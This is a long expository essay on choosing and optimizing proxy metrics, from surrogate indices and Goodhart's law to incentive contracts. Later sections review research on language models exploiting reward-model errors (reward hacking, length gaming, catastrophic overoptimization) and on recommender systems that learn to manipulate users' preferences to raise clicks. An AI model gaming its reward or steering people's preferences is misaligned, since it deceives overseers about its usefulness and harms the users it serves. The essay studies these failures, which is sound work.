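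Suppose a change to the matching service raises the share of members who have a good first date by 4 percentage points and the share who have a third date by 1 point. In a linear model of the older records, a good first date adds 5 points to the chance of a lasting relationship, and a third date adds another 20. The estimated long-term effect is 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points.

The estimate is correct if three conditions hold. First, the treatment groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the surrogates must capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, so that among people with the same surrogates and background, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this criterion in 1989. Third, surrogates and outcomes must relate to each other in the experiment as they did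 in the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of data alone can never show that these assumptions are false.

"The Surrogate Index" tests a method for estimating a program's long-term effects from its short-term results. The test used a job-training program in California and treated the long-term results in Riverside as unknown. With records from three other places, six quarters of data were enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, and the standard errors were 35 percent smaller than those from waiting for the full nine years of data. The result is encouraging, but early employment is an obvious guide to later employment, and all four places ran the same program.

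The smaller standard errors can be misleading because the index is a prediction, which leaves out all the variation in the outcome that the surrogates cannot predict. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the standard errors can be much too small, especially when the surrogates capture little of the outcome's variation. A team with an unpredictable target can therefore get an estimate that looks very precise from surrogates that contain little information about the target. The standard errors also don't account for the risk that Prentice's condition is false.

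A short-term measure may predict a later outcome because a hidden cause affects both. People with more free time, for example, use a product more both now and later, so current use will predict later use even if a change that raises current use has no effect on later use. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the surrogate index method for such cases.

At worst, a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the target, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. In the late 1980s, researchers tested whether suppressing them saves lives. They selected patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to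 encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Either suppressing the beats was itself deadly, or the drugs did harm in some other way that the researchers could not identify.

The paradox can also occur when the surrogate is good for people. Suppose a change leads three-quarters of members to send one more message each, which doesn't affect their chance of a lasting relationship. The other quarter send two fewer, and each lost message lowers their chance by 1 percentage point. Messages rise by an average of 0.25 per member, while the average chance of a lasting relationship falls by 0.5 percentage points. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes an automated check for groups of users in which a proxy and the long-term outcome move in opposite directions, even though they agree overall.

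### What to reward when some results are hard to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in deciding how to pay people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus tied to a noisy measure makes pay depend on luck, and the employer has to compensate an employee who dislikes risk. If the tasks do not compete for effort, the best bonus for each unit of measured result is

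value of the result / (1 + r × c × σ²),

where r is the employee's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the noise variance. Here too, a noisier measure of something valuable rightly gets less weight.

The answer changes if the tasks compete for effort. Suppose a team at the matching service can either build features that produce messages or find out which couples last. The company can count messages, but it cannot measure the second task in time, so a bonus for messages draws effort away from it. Holmström and Milgrom show that this lowers the best bonus for messages. If employees do some useful work without a bonus, the best bonus may even be zero, although the company can count messages perfectly. They apply this to teachers, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

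Noise in the target justifies giving it little weight, but not making the proxy the team's only goal. If important work goes unmeasured, the company may do better to reward the proxy weakly too.

George Baker separated noise from distortion. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that weak incentives can be best even for employees who do not mind risk, if what raises the measure differs from what raises the firm's value. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) represents this with two arrows, one for how much each possible action adds to value and one for how much it adds to the measure. Distortion is the angle θ between them. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus achieves

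cos²θ / (1 + r × σ² / L²)

of the value that perfect incentives would produce, where L is the length of the measure's arrow. The square of Tripuraneni and colleagues' proxy quality has the same form, with the correlation between true effects in place of cos θ. In both cases, a precise measure with some distortion can be better than a noisy measure with none.

Noise does harm in Baker's model because people dislike uncertain pay, and in product experiments because it leads teams to launch the wrong versions. A company with hundreds of launches a year can average out much of this noise, but a team that will be judged on six launches cannot, so the team has a stronger reason to prefer a sensitive metric. The theory does not show how often this affects which metrics real companies choose.

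### When to use the responsive measure

Experience at large platforms gives some support to quick measures. Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the long-term metric itself. This seems to conflict with Google's results, but the participants mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decisions. In Google's data, too, the short-term north star metric never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction, though it missed most of the effects.

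Short-term effects sometimes reverse over time, particularly with changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

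An ordinary two-week test would have shown an effect in the wrong direction in both cases. The participants suspect that published accounts exaggerate how common such reversals are, because reversals make better stories. But the evidence that reversals are rare is selective too, since companies run few long experiments and tend to stop those with very large early effects.

All these examples compare current and later use of a product, so they give little reason to think that engagement is a good proxy for a different kind of outcome, such as a lasting relationship. Even a proxy of the same kind as the outcome was inadequate in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). A rule for choosing which customers to target, trained on one to six months of revenue, did not detectably improve on existing practice by the company's 18-month standard, while a rule trained on a surrogate index did.

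A responsive measure is a sound choice when randomized experiments on similar changes show that effects on the measure agree with effects on the target, and when the current experiment is too small to measure the target well. It becomes a mistake when a team finds a new way to raise the measure. One workshop participant described a company whose past experiments show that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. If the company starts sending notifications every seven days, it will raise day-7 engagement without the changes that used to make it informative. Athey and colleagues make the same point about ads. Clicks may predict purchases when ads are informative, but clickbait can produce clicks from people with no interest in the product.

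It is also a mistake to keep using a proxy out of habit when the experiment is large enough to measure the target, or when a better experiment could measure it. Zito and colleagues advise teams to try larger or longer experiments, or to include only the users whom a change affects, before they build a proxy. Google's teams recalculate their proxy's weights every five to six months. To validate a proxy, the researchers recommend a *long-term holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version for months while everyone else gets the launches selected using the proxy. The combined effect of many launches on the target may be detectable even when the effect of each one is not.

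The matching service might reasonably use the number of messages to choose between two layouts of its profile page, but only if experiments had first shown that layouts that produced more messages also produced more relationships that lasted. Knowing that couples who write more tend to stay together longer is not enough, because a layout can increase messages without producing better-suited couples.

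## What optimizing a weak proxy does to the target

Once the matching service has picked a measure, it ranks profiles by a score and shows the highest first. How much the ranking helps depends on how closely the score follows the target, and no score the service could compute can follow the target more closely than the predictive ceiling allows.

### A limit on every ranking score

Write S for the ranking score, Y for the target and m for the best possible forecast, E[Y|X]. The error of that forecast, Y − m, averages zero at every value of X, so it has no correlation with anything the service computes from X, including S. The covariance of S with Y therefore equals its covariance with m. Dividing by the standard deviations (SD) gives

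correlation(S, Y) = correlation(S, m) × SD(m)/SD(Y) = correlation(S, m) × √ceiling.

No correlation exceeds 1, so a score's correlation with the target cannot exceed the square root of the ceiling. This limit also applies to a score that predicts something else, such as messages, because the service computes that prediction from X too. It does not apply to the number of messages a couple later sends, which nobody knows when the service introduces them.

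The best models for predicting 15-year-olds' lives had an R² of 0.03 for the median outcome, about 0.05 for outcomes such as eviction, and about 0.20 for grades. If no model could do better, the highest possible correlations between predictions and outcomes would be 0.17, 0.22 and 0.45, but better models may be possible.

A score that correlates with its target at 0.17 may be the best possible score for a target that is hard to predict, or a bad choice for a target that is easy to predict.

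### What a weak score can gain

If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, cases whose scores average z standard deviations above the mean have an expected outcome rz standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 percent of scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.17, selecting those cases raises the expected outcome by 0.46 standard deviations.

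| Cases selected | Average score (SDs above mean) | Gain at 0.17 | Gain at 0.22 | Gain at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Top one in a million | 4.95 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 2.21 |

A gain of 0.46 standard deviations can be well worth having. If 10 percent of pairs last, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the gain is about 14 percentage points. About 24 percent of the top-scoring pairs would then last, even though the score explains only 3 percent of the variance. To achieve this, the service would need many candidates for each member and a score that distinguishes between those candidates.

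Stricter selection soon adds little. Choosing one case in a million instead of one in a hundred less than doubles the gain. But in this model, stricter selection never reduces the gain as long as the correlation is positive, however weak. If the score is the best forecast m, this holds without any assumption about distributions, because pairs with a forecast of 24 percent last 24 percent of the time by definition. Stricter selection can therefore do harm only if the score departs from the best forecast.

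### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

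In the regressional case, selecting for a high score also selects for error. The beekeepers' success rate of 20 percent was probably partly luck, and the next 20 pairs will probably do worse. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both claims are right. Shrinking the estimates corrects the service's expectations and improves the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others, but it cannot supply the missing information.

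The extremal case arises when optimization moves a system outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. Suppose each weekly reminder leads a member to send two more messages, and x weekly reminders change the member's chance of a lasting relationship by 0.4x − 0.05x² percentage points. A team that tries one and two reminders will find gains of 0.35 and 0.6 points and may conclude that more reminders are better. The gain peaks at 0.8 points with four reminders and disappears at eight. With ten, members send 20 more messages than with none, but their chance of a lasting relationship is one point lower.

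Causal failures occur when optimization raises the proxy without raising whatever made it predict the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If the proxy therefore rewards length, a language model that learns to write longer answers will score higher without becoming more informative.

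The adversarial case involves other people with their own goals. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a measure of long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to cross-sell, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. The bank's target, like the matching service's, was a relationship that takes years to observe.

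### Rare but enormous errors

How strongly a service can safely optimize a proxy depends partly on how often the proxy is very wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an error, which they assume is independent of the goal, and calculate the average value of the goal among the cases where the proxy is highest.

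If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the average goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the average goal rises and then levels off. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the average goal rises at first, then falls back to where it would be without any selection.

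For example, suppose a software fault multiplies the recorded messages of one randomly chosen pair in 1,000 by 100. Most of the top 10 percent of pairs by recorded messages still write a lot, but most of the top 0.1 percent are pairs with the fault, and they are no more likely to last than pairs in general.

When a measure's errors are independent of the goal, strong selection on it can lose everything that moderate selection gained, but the selected cases will be no worse on average than cases chosen at random. The better a case is, the smaller the error it needs to reach the cutoff, so good cases are at least as likely to be selected as bad ones.

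El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide for errors that follow a power law, under which selecting fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. A matching service whose score is the best forecast of an unpredictable target can select as strictly as it likes with a correlation of 0.17. The size of the correlation is therefore a poor guide to safety. Selecting high scores favors large errors in the power-law case because the error is in the measure, whereas the matching service's noise is in the outcome and doesn't affect the score.

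Similar results hold for language models, which developers often train against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. To keep the language model close to the original, developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original and being no more useful. It only has to produce, very occasionally, an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit.

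The proof shows that such useless models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of usefulness.

Without independence, the shape of the tails matters less than how the errors relate to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and stronger selection makes the average goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give another example, in which large errors are likeliest where the goal is low. Selection there drives the goal to its minimum, and lighter-tailed errors make it fall faster. With normal distributions, they find that the average goal grows in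 proportion to

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They prove this for goals that vary more than the error, and then a + c is always positive, so selection helps. The reverse requires an error that varies more than the goal and tends to be high where the goal is low.

### When the proxy rewards something harmful

Suppose the matching service can measure two independent traits of each pair: how many interests they share, and how much they like chatting for its own sake. Each standard deviation of shared interests adds 3 messages, and each standard deviation of liking to chat adds 4. But people who chat for its own sake put off meeting, so each standard deviation of that trait also lowers the chance of a lasting relationship by 1.5 percentage points. On average, 10 percent of pairs last. The table shows how many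 pairs in the top 1 percent would last if the service ranked pairs by predicted messages or by predicted chance of lasting, for three possible effects of shared interests on that chance.

| Effect of shared interests on chance of lasting | Predictive ceiling | Top 1% by predicted messages | Top 1% by predicted relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 0.020 | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| +2 points | 0.007 | 10.0% | 16.7% |
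| +1 point | 0.004 | 8.4% | 14.8% |

In the first row, the proxy helps but captures less than a third of the possible gain. In the last row, ranking by messages is worse than choosing at random, and stricter selection makes it even worse. All three rows use the same formula for messages, but they differ in how much good the proxy's useful ingredient does compared with the harm from the other one.

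*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a simulation to show how an optimizer can create the harmful ingredient itself. A simulated person moves around a grid to meet five needs, from shelter up to self-actualization, in the order proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The person always goes to the most attractive place they know for their current need and stays until it is met. The optimizer can change the number of places that offer belonging, how attractive they are, and how quickly they satisfy that need.

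When the optimizer maximized flourishing, which Lehman measures by the average number of needs met, engagement also rose because the person spent less time wandering. When it maximized engagement, both measures rose at first. Then the optimizer began using very attractive places that barely satisfy the need, because these keep people longest, and flourishing fell. Lehman acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The simulated person never learns to avoid attractive but unsatisfying places, as many real people eventually would. The simulation still shows that a proxy and a target can rise together for a while even though maximizing the proxy harms the target.

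A proxy can also miss large gains without rewarding anything harmful. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items per visit. Everyone mildly likes popular items. A small share p of users love niche items, valuing them at (1 − p)/p, and the rest value them at −1. Engagement measures whether the user picks either item, but not how much they enjoy it.

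If p is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing a niche item. An alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item and drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest they do not like it. For a platform that values each visit 1 percent less than the one before, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12 percent and raises users' average utility by 53 percent. Engagement falls only slightly because most users can still pick the popular item. A platform that values only the current visit would lose 10.6 percent of its engagement.

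The 53 percent figure assumes that the fewer users love niche items, the more they love them. If only 1 percent of users love niche items, they value a niche item at 99 and a popular item at 1. They receive the whole gain, while everyone else loses slightly. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of taste, which the platform did not know in advance, and found the same conflict only when few enough users liked niche items. More generally, the model shows that an outcome that is unpredictable at the first visit can become clear after a few choices, but only if the platform offers them.

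### Overoptimization in language models

Most of the experimental evidence on over-optimizing a proxy comes from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the standard design, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. Researchers train a smaller proxy on the gold model's preferences, optimize answers against the proxy and measure how the gold score changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then leveled off or fell. They warned against extrapolating from this result, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

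Some imperfect proxies don't produce that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The paper also cites mathematical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall before it improves.

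Recent experiments have found both mild and severe declines in performance on the target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. On medical questions, an independent score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 of training and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

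A less accurate proxy can be the better one to optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating.

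In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A writer that learned from an untrained version of the same judge had reached 542 by that point. The judges differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold judge was itself a model that matched Reddit votes on 79 percent of story pairs. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The results are weak evidence about which kind of judge is better in general, but they show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can be misleading once the writer produces stories unlike them.

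How much pressure a proxy can bear also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain grows as slowly as it does in the table of selection gains, and for the same reason, since both come from picking the best of many normal draws. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

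More data also helps slowly. If every answer is relevant to every question, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent. Over that range, the peak gold score in the experiments closely followed the predicted curve (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

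*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable AI. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective with enough competence leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting capability to the right degree both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The theorem does not establish how often real systems meet its conditions, but it is consistent with the experiments in showing that a proxy can be useful under moderate optimization pressure and harmful under more.

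### From more code to more software in use

Software development offers a measured example of how a large gain can shrink on the way from an early proxy to an outcome closer to the target. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For all the tools together, they estimated these effects:

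| Measure | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, and releases rose by 30 percent. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan article by Eastwood, notes that the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous tools, which cannot release software directly. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The share of apps that failed to find even a modest audience grew.

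Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work, such as reviewing code, that AI had not sped up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two have equal weight in their production formula, tripling the incoming code raises a stage's output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

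A manager who judged the tools by commits would greatly overestimate their effect on finished software, but would be right that it was positive. Usage may have stayed flat because the additional apps are poor or because people need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so matching may not have removed every difference between adopters and the comparison group. The study does not show that developers were trying to maximize commits. A proxy can become a less accurate measure of its target simply because a new tool makes the proxy much easier to produce.

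### Does low predictability make harm likelier?

A low ceiling does not by itself make a helpful score harmful. In the formula for the correlation between score and target, the ceiling affects only the size of the correlation, and correlation(S, m) determines its sign. If every trait in the worked example had half as much effect on relationships, the ceiling would fall to a quarter of its original value. The first row's gain from ranking by messages would then fall from 3.2 to 1.6 points, and the last row's loss would also halve.

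Harm becomes more likely if the benefits become harder to predict while the side effects stay the same, as happens from the first row of the example to the last. This pattern may be common, because a relationship's success depends on details that few profiles contain, while wasted time or constant interruptions do about the same damage to everyone. No study has measured how common it is.

Harm is also harder to notice when the outcome is noisy. Suppose a change increases messages but lowers the share of members who find a lasting relationship from 10 to 9.5 percent. Detecting the loss would take about 56,000 members on each version and three years, during which the team might launch several more similar changes.

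None of these experiments varied only how predictable the target was while keeping the proxy and the optimization pressure on it fixed. The closest is a test by Aouad and colleagues, who reversed a third of the proxy's training labels by adding random noise to the gold model's preferences. The best achievable quality still rose with more data, following nearly the same kind of curve as without the noise. The noise did not make optimization harmful in this test, but it was unrelated to any feature the proxy could learn to reward.

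## Whether systems make people more predictable

The calculations so far have treated people's tastes as fixed. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms change them. In his account, an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

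Predictability brings clicks when it helps the system choose what to show. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but not profitable. Suppose Ana says yes only to outgoing men on half of all evenings and only to quiet men on the other half, and the matching service has no information about which kind of evening it is. It gets a yes half the time, whichever kind of man it shows. If weeks of seeing mostly outgoing men lead her to prefer them on 80 percent of evenings, the service can show her outgoing men and get a yes 80 percent of the time, even though her chance of a lasting relationship may not have changed.

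A learner can discover this strategy only if four conditions hold. What the service shows Ana now has to influence what she wants later. The objective has to count her later yeses, because otherwise changing her taste brings no reward. The learner also has to try different sequences of profiles, each on enough people to detect the influence. Three kinds of profile allow about 200 trillion different sequences of 30, so even a large platform can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the learner has to generalize from those. Finally, the later gain in yeses has to exceed the number lost while the service is changing her taste.

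### Learning about people and steering them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the cases it helps to bring about:

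PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning assumes that D stays the same whatever the model predicts.

One of their examples, retold here with invented numbers, shows what changes without that assumption. Half of a site's users lean toward football and half lean away from it. A model predicts that users in the first group will click on a football story with probability 0.5 + θ, and those in the second with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ), where μ is the users' own leaning and ε is the strength of the model's influence. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

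| Model | Predicted clicks, first group | Actual clicks, first group | Average squared error | Predictive ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 50% for everyone | 50% | 70% | 0.250 | 0.16 |
| After first training | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.23 |
| After repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 | 0.28 |

Retraining stops changing the model once θ reaches μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable* because it is the best model for the data it produces. The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33. This model exaggerates how much the groups differ, which pushes them further apart and so lowers its overall error.

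In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research that followed, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) divide a new model's performative risk into two parts. One is its error on people as they are under the current model, which a developer reduces by *learning*. The other is the change in error from the new model's effect on people, which they call *steering*. Replacing the stable model in the example with the exaggerating one raises error on current users by 0.007, but the resulting change in users lowers error by 0.011.

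Most of the rise in the predictive ceiling, from 0.16 to 0.25, does not require an incentive to steer users. At each step, the developer fits the model to the latest data, and users become more predictable as a side effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning systems also converges to stability. These systems adapt to their own influence without searching for the model that would best exploit it.

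A model's accuracy cannot show whether it anticipated outcomes or helped shape them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such models generate never contradict their predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true results.

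How much a platform can gain by steering people depends on how much its choices can change what they do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power. A platform without this power can gain only by learning to predict people better. *Performative Power* (2022) estimates a lower bound on this power from real search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21 percent increase. The ad's position substantially influenced what people clicked at that moment, but this result does not show that the ads changed what people wanted afterward.

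### Learners that look only one step ahead

A system trained only to get the next click should not learn to change what a user wants next week. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether later gains affect what such systems learn. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a behavior would improve the system's score but the system does not learn that behavior.

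In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced the current reward by half a point and added a full point to the next round's reward. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the present reward, so it should never have cooperated, and a simple learner almost never did. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation often spread even though the reward was the same, because agents that had cooperated in the previous round were now scoring higher.

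A product team that keeps whichever version has the most active users also selects on results that build up over time. A company could therefore favor models that change users, even if it trains every model to optimize only for the next click. This would require the same users to stay on the same version long enough for the change to affect the metric, but most product experiments last only weeks.

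Even without this kind of selection, Q-learning, a standard learning method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and it credited that reward to its current choice. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

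Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Selection among 20 learners made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 percent. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. A site's audience can become more predictable because some people leave, even if nobody who stays has changed. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so their evidence is about how selection amplifies that influence.

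### Learners that plan ahead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues studied systems that maximize engagement over a whole series of recommendations. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users gradually move toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie in some regions of the circle choose less randomly, so a system can get more engagement from them.

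The researchers measured the value of users' choices in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| System | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
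| Plans ahead, scored on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead got 31 percent more engagement than the one-step system, but its users ended up with choices that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The one-step system moved users in the same direction, but not as far. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a planning system would act on the incentive. Original preferences are also an imperfect standard, because people can have good reasons to change their minds.

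Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a precise test for steering. A system exploits *user tampering* if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

They trained a Q-learning system to recommend 30 political articles to each of five kinds of simulated user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It could choose left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. Seeing the other side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 percent. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their views. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, although these got few clicks, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did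 the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same strategy appeared with kinds of users that were not in its training.

The strategy increases total clicks only if the influence is large. A strongly left-wing user in this simulation starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If nothing changed, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the system first recommends eight right-wing articles, those would get 0.8 clicks on average, so the 22 left-wing articles that follow must get at least 11.2 to match that total. The user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles would have to rise from 40 to 51 percent.

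Even in this favorable setting, a crude alternative performed about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could sometimes rule out manipulative strategies with little loss in performance, if it could recognize them.

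### Experiments on real feeds

A field experiment from China shows that a real recommendation system and its users can change each other's behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform made a random tenth of its users more likely to see videos in which celebrities told them to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one such video. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

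Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system learning from the campaign that some people enjoyed celebrity videos, which it had rarely shown them before. The system then showed them more of these videos.

If this explanation is right, the system became better at predicting these users by learning their existing tastes rather than changing those tastes. Usage records cannot fully rule out that the videos created a new interest. Either way, the platform's attempt to get people to sleep kept them awake, and nothing suggests that the algorithm planned this.

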